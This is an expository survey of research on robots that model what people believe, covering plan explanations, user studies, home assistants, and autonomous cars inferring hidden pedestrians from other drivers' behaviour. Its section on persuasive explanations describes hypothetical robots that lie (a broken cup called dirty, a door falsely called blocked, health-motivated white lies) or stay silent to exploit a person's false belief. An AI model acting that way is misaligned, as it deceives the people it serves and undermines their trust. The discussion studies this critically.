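The planner was tested on making breakfast, word puzzles, search and rescue, and randomly generated tasks, against a baseline version that assumed its partner shared all its beliefs. Given enough time to search, the new planner succeeded more often on the random tasks, and it failed less often at every time limit. When it didn't succeed, it had usually found no good action in time and did nothing, while the baseline tended to take a wrong one. Planning time rose steeply with the number of rules on which the two agents disagreed.

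In these tests, two copies of the same program worked together, each could see everything the other did, and neither took a break. The planner can represent a partner who wouldn't believe the robot's explanation, but the designer has to enter that in advance, as with any plausibility model. Such partners may be common, since most people rejected the correction from Hellou and colleagues' robot.

### What people want from an explanation

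Kambhampati's group also tested its theory on people. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), participants played the robot in the collapsed-building task. They saw the true map, a route, and the outdated map that a teammate was using, and marked the corrections the teammate needed to see that the route was the best one. Most of the 12 people in one group marked every difference between the maps. The 10 people in another group, who had to use as little information as possible, mostly marked the minimal set that the algorithm would have chosen. So people can find minimal explanations, but they don't seem to prefer them when they can say as much as they like. Many also wrote extra comments, and were less sure that corrections were sufficient than that they were necessary.

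A different group of 27 people then played the supervisor. They judged whether routes were the best available, and could ask for an explanation, which came as changes to their map. People who asked for one judged the route correctly in most cases, even when the explanation covered only the actions in the plan and showed only that the route was passable. That is encouraging, but nobody judged the same routes without the option of an explanation.

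About a third of the time, participants asked for an explanation even when the route was already the best on their own map. The scoring encouraged this. A right answer earned 50 points, a wrong one lost 20 and asking for an explanation lost 5, so asking raised the expected score if it made a right answer more likely by over about 7 percentage points. The requests also suggest that people can't always tell when a plan is the best one, although the theory assumes they can. The exact share is doubtful, because the paper counts 447 cases, but 27 people with 12 maps each make 324.

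Explanations can be much shorter when the robot knows which alternative, which philosophers call the foil, the person has in mind. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) describe a version of model reconciliation in which the robot's plan only has to be better than the plans the person names, not every other plan.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, built these explanations into agent programs that choose actions from stored beliefs, goals and preferences. In one example, an agent takes its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. Asked why, it gives six reasons, including that Ann was out of her office, which also has coffee. Asked why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, it gives two: it had its own card and prefers to use it. In 1,000 randomly generated cases, the typical contrastive answer was about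 the same length whenever the full answer had more than ten reasons.

He then showed people three decisions by a pancake-making robot and three by a search-and-rescue drone, with a full explanation, a contrastive explanation or no explanation. After he excluded careless and inconsistent responses, 104 remained. The table gives median trust on a five-point scale.

| Explanation | Pancake robot | Rescue drone |
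|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full | 3.0 or 3.17 | 3.0 or 3.17 |

The paper is inconsistent about which of the two medians for full explanations belongs to the robot and which to the drone. For both systems, trust was significantly higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones. Neither kind differed significantly from giving no explanation, so the study doesn't show that contrastive explanations are better than none. In two of the six scenarios, people who got a full explanation were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who got none.

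People preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant difference in the rest. Winikoff suspects that a badly chosen foil explains one of the cases where people preferred the full explanation. The contrastive explanation said why the robot hadn't tossed the pancake to flip it, but left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Anyone who had never thought of tossing it got an answer to a question they hadn't asked. He advises letting users name the foil themselves.

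These results concern trust and opinions, and the systems in the scenarios behaved sensibly. A harder test would include bad decisions, to see whether an explanation helps people catch them.

### The listener's picture is a guess

The robot needs to know how the listener understands the robot's task. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that her behaviour shows how she understands her own task, so the robot needs another source of information. A nurse who always takes the stairs, for example, may think the lift is broken or may like the exercise.

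A robot that is unsure what a person knows can mark the uncertain parts of its model of that person, give each a probability, and look for an explanation that works for many of the possible listeners. Such explanations tend to be longer, as when Mary mentions both the rain and the hole. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) likewise treats the robot's version of the human model as an approximation of the real one. The robot could also collect people's reactions to its behaviour and learn from them which information makes a step understandable, without a full model of any person.

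Another remedy is to infer the mistake from the person's question. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheelchair-mounted robot arm for people with severe motor impairments. A user who asks "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?" evidently thinks the robot knows about such a cup and can see it. A language model compares the user's words with the robot's list of known objects, the objects it currently detects, and the conditions for each action. It then reports the first mismatch it finds, for instance that the robot doesn't see a green mug. The robot does this without keeping a model of the user.

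She can also correct the robot. If it refuses to open a drawer because it thinks the drawer is already open, she can tell it that the drawer is closed, and it updates its record. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) similarly assumes that neither side is likely to have a complete picture. Most of the work from Arizona instead assumes that the robot is right and the person needs correcting.

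Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. All of its explanations for why it couldn't find an object were correct, as were 79% of its explanations for why an action was blocked and 78% of its suggestions for fixing a failure to see an object. Many errors came from the names the robot stored for objects. For example, it stored a kitchen cabinet under the product name "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes took for a bag. Adding a short dictionary of such names raised the accuracy of its explanations for blocked actions to 92%. One of the researchers and the same language model graded the answers, and the team has not yet run a study with users.

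The method works only if the person asks a question. The nurse who confidently walks to room 4 has none, so a robot that waits for one will not stop her.

### Explanations that persuade without informing

An explanation can satisfy a listener even if it is false. The survey *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021) gives the example of a robot that breaks a cup, buys a new one and tells its owner that the old cup was dirty. This counts as an explanation under Shvo and colleagues' definition, because the owner now believes there was a reason for the new cup and has no contradictory beliefs. They treat truthfulness as a separate requirement.

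*What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) cites a finding that explanations after a robot's error repair trust better in people who already like robots. The suggested reason is that an explanation lets them keep their good opinion of robots.

The shortest explanation of a robot's behavior can be a lie. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) describes a rescuer who takes a roundabout route. Explaining it truthfully means telling a teammate about several piles of rubble, but falsely saying that one door is blocked would explain it just as well. If the truth takes three statements, the lie saves two. Model reconciliation avoids such lies only because its designers allow no correction that contradicts the robot's own model. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) notes that without this rule, a personal assistant could tell its owner white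 lies to make them eat more healthily.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people online about such behaviour in a rescue team. Respondents split into two camps on whether it was acceptable to steer a teammate away from an area by falsely saying it had been searched. Their answers depended little on whether the liar or the teammate was a person or a robot. They were more tolerant of the white lie about the door, especially when a person told it to a robot, which about 60% approved of. When they heard that the teammate would find out, approval of the white lie fell unless the teammate was a robot.

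A robot that is barred from making false statements can still choose what to reveal and to whom. In an example from Sreedharan and colleagues, two factories hold two packages each, and a delivery truck picks up two of the four while a partner and a rival observe. The partner can tell from barcodes which factory a package came from, but the rival can't. If the truck takes one package from each factory, neither observer learns which two it is carrying. If it takes both from factory A, the partner knows which two they are, while the rival can't rule out any of the six possible pairs.

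A robot can also take advantage of a false belief by keeping quiet. For example, it might need a cart for the surgical ward when the nurse's cart is in room 7 but she thinks it is in room 4. If the robot is programmed only to make its own delivery, it does better by saying nothing, because telling her would take a few seconds and it might lose the cart. Shvo's kitchen robot spoke up because its program looked for a plan that achieved Alice's goal. A designer could require any robot to apply the pasta planner's test and correct a false belief whenever that belief would change what the person does, even when the mistake helps the robot.

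## Strangers in buildings and on roads

A hospital robot that meets the same nurse every day can learn what she usually wants and keep a record of what she has seen, but it can't do this for a visitor who comes round a corner and is gone five seconds later. Researchers disagree about whether perspective-taking is still worthwhile with such strangers, who share no task with the robot and whose goals it doesn't know.

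A robot may struggle to infer what strangers believe because it often doesn't know what they want. When the nurse reached for a box of gloves, the robot could infer what she believed only because it had some idea of what she wanted. A visitor who stops in the middle of a corridor may have noticed a wet floor, or her phone may have rung. The robot could instead be careful around everyone, or predict people's movements from recordings of how others moved, without estimating what anyone believes.

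Walls and doors block a stranger's view, so an observer can use their positions to infer some of what the stranger cannot know. Strangers also share some goals. Almost every driver wants to avoid hitting a pedestrian, so a driver who brakes hard has probably seen something.

### Corners, doors and lifts

Suppose a robot approaches a blind corner at 1 metre per second, and a visitor approaches from the other side at 1.4. The wall hides them from each other. If both keep to the inside wall and first see each other when they are 1.5 metres apart, they have about 0.6 seconds to react. If the robot swings wide, which it can do without knowing anything about her, they see each other at 4 metres and have 1.7 seconds.

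Perspective-taking matters when a robot knows more than the person it is about to meet. If a ceiling camera shows the robot that a person is coming, it still should not expect her to make room, because she can't see the camera's picture and may not know the robot is there.

Someone leaving an office last saw the corridor when she went in, so she doesn't know about a robot that has parked outside the door since then. The robot can infer this even about a stranger, because it only has to remember whether the door has been open since it arrived and whether the door has a window.

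People riding in a lift can't see who is waiting on the next floor, and people on that floor can't tell whether a robot inside is about to get out. Someone who got in at the third floor missed anything the robot announced at the first. The robot can account for all of this by keeping a record of sightings that starts when a person comes into view, but the record leaves out what she saw earlier. If the east lift broke down in the morning, the robot can't tell whether a visitor who arrives at noon already knows, so it has to guess or tell her anyway.

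### Imagining the view from where someone stands

Alcedo, Lima and Alami (2025), in *Perspective-Shifted Neuro-Symbolic World Models*, had a simulated robot follow a person to a destination the robot did not know, as it might in a hospital or a shop. Their 2026 Schrödinger bridge is a later version of this system.

The robot models only its immediate surroundings in detail. Anything outside them that affects what happens there is an influence $u$, and the other person's belief is one such influence. The chance that the surroundings change from $x$ to $x'$ when the robot takes action $a$ is

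$$\sum_{u} I(u \mid h)\;\dot T(x' \mid x, a, u)$$

$I$ gives the probability of each influence, based on the robot's past actions and surroundings $h$, and $\dot T$ gives the probability of the change under that influence. Suppose a puddle lies on the left of the corridor. A person who has seen it keeps right 90% of the time, and someone who hasn't seen it does so 20% of the time. If the robot estimates a 70% chance that she has seen it, the chance that she keeps right is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%.

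To estimate her belief, the robot simulates walking to her position and predicts how its view would change with each step. It learned to make these predictions from 3,000 practice runs on random maps, or about 300,000 steps. It moved at random in half of the runs and followed a planner with access to the whole map in the other half. A second network then learned by trial and error how to follow her, using the robot's belief and its estimate of hers.

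The maps were 9 by 9 cells, and the robot saw a 5-by-5 patch. Robots given an estimate of the person's belief earned substantially more reward than robots given random numbers instead, and their results approached those of robots given her true belief. The random numbers are a weak baseline because a network that receives them first has to learn to ignore them. A comparison with robots given no belief input would be fairer. The imagined views sometimes contained misplaced walls or a destination that was not there.

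The method does not help at a blind corner, because it estimates a person's belief only while the robot can see her and fills in random values otherwise. It also considers only what she could see from her present position, ignoring what she saw on the way there, and assumes that she perceives and moves as the robot does.

### Homes that track what people believe

*Visual Theory of Mind for Human-Agent Collaboration in Smart Environments* (Hoffmann, Sarkadi and Panisson) describes a home assistant that tells people where things are but leaves out what they already know. One program finds the person in the picture from a fixed camera, and another works out how she is standing. The system keeps one list of what each cupboard contains and another of where she thinks things are. A language model uses both lists and her goal to write the advice.

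In one scene, a woman wants to drink wine and already knows the bottle is in cabinet 1, so the assistant tells her only where to find a glass. In another, she wants to make pancakes. She knows there is butter in the microwave but wrongly thinks the eggs are in cabinet 3. The assistant tells her that the eggs are in the fridge and lists the flour, milk, sugar and salt, but doesn't mention the butter.

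The paper is unclear about where the wine glass is in an earlier scene. The assistant sent the person to cabinet 3, which matches the picture's caption, but the printed list of contents puts the wine glass in cabinet 1 and only a water glass in cabinet 3.

Fourteen computing and engineering students and professionals rated the advice in 11 scenes, and in most scenes over 70% of the ratings were "good" or "excellent". The raters saw the goal and any belief the assistant was working from, so they judged whether the advice suited that belief. Their ratings don't measure whether a camera could have discovered it. Scene 5 drew the most criticism. If the questionnaire used the paper's numbering, that was the pancake scene with the false belief about the eggs.

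In these examples the goal came from something the person had said earlier, and the beliefs were part of the input. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that the assistant could fill in the beliefs itself. When someone opens a cabinet, it would record that she has seen what is inside. Their system has run only on videos of a simulated household, and they leave real homes to future work. The person-following robot has also run only on simulated scenes.

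Unlike an assistant at home, a robot in a crowd of strangers can't add to its record every day, but it can still learn from the people it sees. The robot in *Occlusion-Aware Crowd Navigation Using People as Sensors* (2022) learns to infer where hidden pedestrians are from how visible people move, and to plan its path accordingly. The idea of using people as sensors came from research on driving.

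### Why a braking driver is evidence

A driverless car is in the right-hand lane of a road with two lanes in its direction. A van parked on the right hides a pedestrian crossing ahead from the car. A driver further ahead in the left-hand lane has a clear view of the crossing, and she slows down.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody is crossing at any given moment. If somebody is, the driver stops 60% of the time, slows 25% of the time, and keeps her speed in the remaining 15%, perhaps because the pedestrian is waiting for her to pass. If nobody is, she stops 2% of the time and slows 10% of the time, for example to look for a parking space. When she slows, Bayes' rule gives

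$$P(\text{crossing} \mid \text{slows}) = \frac{0.25 \times 0.05}{0.25 \times 0.05 + 0.10 \times 0.95} = 12\%$$

This assumes that she can see the crossing. The van may be in her way too, or she may be looking at her phone. If the car estimates only an even chance that she can see it, her behaviour is weaker evidence, because a driver who can't see a pedestrian drives as if there were none.

| What the driver ahead does | Chance of a pedestrian if she can see the crossing | Chance if there is only an even chance that she can |
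|---|---|---|
| Keeps her speed | 0.9% | 3.0% |
| Slows | 12% | 8% |
| Stops | 61% | 45% |

Suppose a self-driving car slows whenever the chance of a pedestrian is above 2%. If the driver ahead keeps her speed, the car can do the same, but only if it is sure that she has a clear view. To make this inference, the car needs a map of what blocks her view and the assumption that she wants to avoid hitting anyone. It doesn't need to know who she is or where she is going.

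### Other drivers as sensors

*People as Sensors* (Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2017) named the idea and tested it on this kind of scene. Five people drove a simulator for about an hour each, in 1,440 short trials, half of which had a pedestrian appear from behind a bus stop. The researchers used part of the data to estimate how likely each pattern of braking and accelerating was for each position of the pedestrian. A second, simulated car that couldn't see the pedestrian then applied Bayes' rule to the driver's behavior to fill in the hidden part of its map. On a measure of difference from the true map, it scored 0.17 on average, compared with 1.09 for a car that ignored the driver.

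The results were weaker on video of real streets. A uniform guess gave the pedestrian's true position a probability of 0.064. The method raised this to 0.257 when the driver had stopped, but only to 0.080 when the driver was slowing. When the driver was moving fast, the method lowered it to 0.002, even though a pedestrian was there. A driver who hasn't noticed a hidden pedestrian, or who expects them to wait, can therefore make the pedestrian's presence seem much less likely.

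Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019), in *Behavior Planning of Autonomous Cars with Social Perception*, connected the inference to the car's own driving. Their car updates its belief $b$ about the hidden situation $x$ after seeing another driver's action $u$:

$$b(x \mid u) \propto b(x)\,P(u \mid x), \qquad P(u \mid x) \propto e^{-Q^*(x,u)}$$

$Q^*$ is the lowest total cost the driver could achieve after that action if $x$ were the case. Braking on a clear road wastes her time, so the formula assigns it a low probability unless somebody is crossing. The formula is the softmax rule of Bayesian theory of mind, applied to a stranger whose preferences the car has learned from recordings of other drivers.

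In a simulated version of the van problem, an aggressive planner that ignored hidden pedestrians braked hard when it saw one and still failed to give way. A conservative planner slowed for a pedestrian who wasn't there. Sun and colleagues' planner slowed when there was a hidden pedestrian and kept its speed when there wasn't. They tested only this scene, and their planner ignores any possibility whose probability falls below a set threshold. If another driver failed to notice a pedestrian, the planner's estimate that someone was there could fall below that threshold, and the car would then plan as if the crossing were empty. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) also deals with planning around a possible hidden pedestrian.

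Real junctions have several drivers to learn from. Itkina, Mun and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors*, trained a network on recordings from a busy junction without traffic lights. From one second of a driver's movement, the network predicts several possible maps of the area about 30 metres around the front of the car. It predicts several because a driver at constant speed may have an empty road ahead or be following other traffic.

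The car then combines the maps. For each square metre, it converts each driver's evidence into three weights: one for "occupied", one for "free" and a fixed 5% for "don't know". If the evidence from each of two drivers makes it 70% likely that a square is occupied, the combined estimate is 82%. This rule assumes that the drivers' evidence is independent, so 82% is too high if the second driver stopped only because the first one did.

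The system ran 56 times a second, fast enough for a moving car. It classified 72% of the hidden squares correctly, compared with 68% for the 2017 method extended to several drivers. But on occupied squares it was right only 66% of the time, compared with 83% for the older method. Most squares are empty, so they dominate the overall score. The researchers say the older method tended to classify squares as occupied. That may be the safer error for a car, which must avoid hitting people.

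### Learned models of hidden traffic

Newer networks learn the whole task from large collections of recorded traffic. Rothenhäusler, Mazzola and colleagues (2026), in *Don't double it*, place a grid of points 1.5 metres apart over everything the car can't see. For each point, their network predicts whether a car, a bicycle, a pedestrian or nothing is there, and where any road user there will go in the next four seconds.

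Rothenhäusler and colleagues started from a model that raised far too many false alarms. At its usual settings, fewer than 2% of the points it marked as occupied were correct. During its training, a guess slightly to one side of a hidden car counted as both a miss and a false alarm, so the network learned to mark the whole area. The researchers instead match each real road user with one nearby guess before scoring. In the most obstructed scenes, this raised the score from 0.18 to 0.28, where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect, and guesses within 2 metres count as correct.

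This network is not given information about which drivers can see the hidden area. It may have learned to infer what is there from those drivers' behavior, or it may mostly keep track of vehicles that were in view a moment earlier. The published scores don't distinguish between these possibilities. In one of the two illustrated scenes, the network located a car it had seen before and missed one it had never seen. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) also says that learned methods still struggle to predict what is in a blind zone.

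### Predicting reactions without beliefs

A car may also need to know how people will respond to it. Sun and colleagues take this part of their planner from work by Dorsa Sadigh and co-authors in 2016. It treats a person as choosing the best response to whatever the car does:

$$u_H^* = \arg\min_{u_H} C_H(x, u_R, u_H)$$

Here $u_R$ is the car's planned movement, $u_H$ is the person's, and $C_H$ is the cost to the person. A merging car can use this to predict that the driver behind will slow down if it starts to move over, so it doesn't have to wait for a large gap.

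The prediction assumes that the driver has seen the car. Suppose that drivers who notice a merging car make room 95% of the time, and drivers who don't notice it do so 5% of the time, by chance. If one driver in ten doesn't notice, 86% will make room. A planner that assumes every driver notices will predict 5 failures in every 100 merges, when there will be 14.

Sometimes both parties can see everything and only their intentions are unknown. *Self-Driving Negotiator* (2026) tests language models in this situation. Two cars reach an unmarked junction together, and the model has to judge from the other car's movement whether its driver means to go first. Nobody has a false belief about the road, so the model only needs to estimate the other driver's goal.

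Caution requires no model of other people. *OnCue* (2026) reports how often five planners hit a pedestrian in simulated tests, both when the pedestrian is hidden as a real obstacle would hide them and when the planner has a full view. Judging by their name, the "anticipatory" tests probably require a car to slow down before the pedestrian appears. IDM is a standard rule for keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead.

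| Planner | 59 "reactive" tests: hidden | Full view | 16 "anticipatory" tests: hidden | Full view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM, basic | 29% | 5% | 88% | 31% |
| IDM, conservative | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| IDM, allows for hidden areas | 2% | 5% | 25% | 31% |
| PDM-Closed | 34% | 25% | 44% | 38% |
| LatentDriver | 58% | 56% | 50% | 50% |

The conservative rule hit nobody when the pedestrian set off at a fixed moment. Part of this success came from the timing, because a slow car may have arrived after the crossing was clear. When the pedestrian set off in response to the car's approach, the rule hit someone in 3% of the first set of tests and in two of the 16 in the second. These figures also don't include the time lost by driving slowly, and avoiding that loss is the main reason to infer anything about hidden pedestrians. A better guess about what is hidden would hardly help LatentDriver, which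 hit pedestrians about as often when it could see them.

*DriveMind* (2026) reports that adding belief tracking to a driving model raised its average score across five skills from 37% to 58% on Bench2Drive, a set of simulated driving tests. Skills that depend on other road users improved most, with giving way rising from 30% to 70% and overtaking from 58% to 91%, while obeying traffic signs barely changed (34% to 37%). These scores alone don't show that a car benefits from working out what other drivers believe, because "belief" in driving research often means the car's own estimate of the scene, and a better estimate of where other cars are would also help with giving way.

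### What operators say they use

Companies that run driverless taxis mostly describe how their cars predict what others will do. Waymo (2019) said that its cars predict how everything around them will move, using information such as speed, trajectory and road context. Waymo's *VectorNet* (2020) describes a learned model for predicting, for example, whether a car will merge or a cyclist will turn left. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, uses a network that learns how people on foot and in cars affect each other. An article on Amazon Science compares this to two people in a corridor who see each other and both shift course a little. Zoox's model also accounts for how its vehicle's actions affect other drivers, who then affect the vehicle.

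Waymo (2026) describes ReD, a model of how a careful and competent human driver updates beliefs as a situation develops, handles uncertainty about what others intend, and chooses whether to brake or swerve. Because ReD models a human driver, it isn't evidence that Waymo's own software plans this way.

Prediction can go wrong when each side waits for the other. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* summarises a column by a writer named Fowler, who stepped onto a crosswalk, looked at the approaching car and waited to see whether it would stop. In a week he recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars that didn't. The company told him that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. A pedestrian who waits because he doubts the car will stop looks much like one who doesn't want to cross, and if the car drives on, it confirms his doubt. To tell the two apart,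 the car would have to model what he believes it will do, which is second-order reasoning. The car could instead stop for anyone on a crosswalk, as Fowler thinks the law requires.

Accidents may reveal more about how such software works. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a young pedestrian in Santa Monica. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the company contacted the federal road safety agency that day, and the agency said it intended to investigate.

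Operators also put information where people who lack it will see it. Waymo's *Keeping riders and other road users safe with Safe Exit features* (2023) describes warnings to riders about to open a door when a cyclist is coming. Electrek reports that the warnings are audible and visible, and that icons on the roof alert passers-by. TechSpot's *Waymo driverless cars will introduce new visual cues to state their intentions* describes two more roof signals: moving grey and white rectangles when the car is giving way, and a yellow figure when somebody is crossing. A driver stuck behind the car can learn from the yellow figure that somebody is crossing, which the car in the van example had to infer. The car can show the signal to everyone without estimating what anyone has seen.

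### Explaining a stop to a passenger

A passenger in a driverless car may not see why it brakes. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) considers a car that is about to change lanes when another vehicle cuts in from the left, and the car brakes to a stop. Montese's method explains this from the outside, using recordings of how the car behaves.

The recordings become a graph of situations. An arrow from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ carries the probability that the car takes action $a$ in $s$ and ends up in $s'$:

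$$P(s', a \mid s) = P(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s, a)$$

The researcher lists the desires the car may have, such as letting a pedestrian cross. The car's intention to fulfil a desire is the total probability of all the paths from its present situation that lead to fulfilling it.

Suppose the car brakes for a pedestrian at a crossing 80% of the time, and braking stops it in time 90% of the time. Its intention to let the pedestrian cross is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. On an icy road, the car might always brake but stop in time only 72% of the time, which gives the same value. To tell the two cases apart, Montese adds "potential intention", the highest value the car could reach if it chose every action to let the pedestrian cross. This is 0.9 on the dry road and 0.72 on the icy one, so the car could have done more for the pedestrian only on the dry road.

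For the lane change, the method gives the answer "The AV stopped because it had a high intention to avoid collisions". A passenger who was looking at her phone learns little from this, since she would expect any car to avoid collisions. Montese's ongoing work aims to give a fuller answer, that the car meant to change lanes and stay safe, detected a nearby vehicle, and put safety first. This tells her about the vehicle she missed, but the method would give the same answer to a passenger who had watched it cut in, whereas model reconciliation would start from what the passenger doesn't know.

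A driverless car's behaviour is harder to explain to a passenger when the car has only inferred the cause. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) includes a scene in which a building hides the main road to the left. A car coming from the right rolls to a stop, so the driverless car infers that something is coming from the left and gives way. One of the test questions is why it would not turn when there is no vehicle to give way to, as a passenger looking at an empty road would ask. A useful answer has to mention the hidden vehicle, and the passenger may also need the evidence for it.

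In the van example, what the car should say depends on how much of the scene the passenger took in.

| What the passenger saw | What the car could say |
|---|---|
| The pedestrian | nothing |
| The driver ahead slowing, but not the reason | "Someone may be crossing behind the van." |
| Neither | "The car ahead slowed and the van is blocking my view, so someone may be crossing." |

The car may not know which row applies. It could guess from whether the passenger's head was up, or give the longest version, which takes her a few seconds at most to hear. Saying "may" matters more than choosing the right row. When the driver ahead only slows, the chance of a pedestrian in this example is 12%, so a car that said "someone is crossing" would usually be wrong. The passenger would look for a pedestrian, see none, and have reason to doubt the next explanation.
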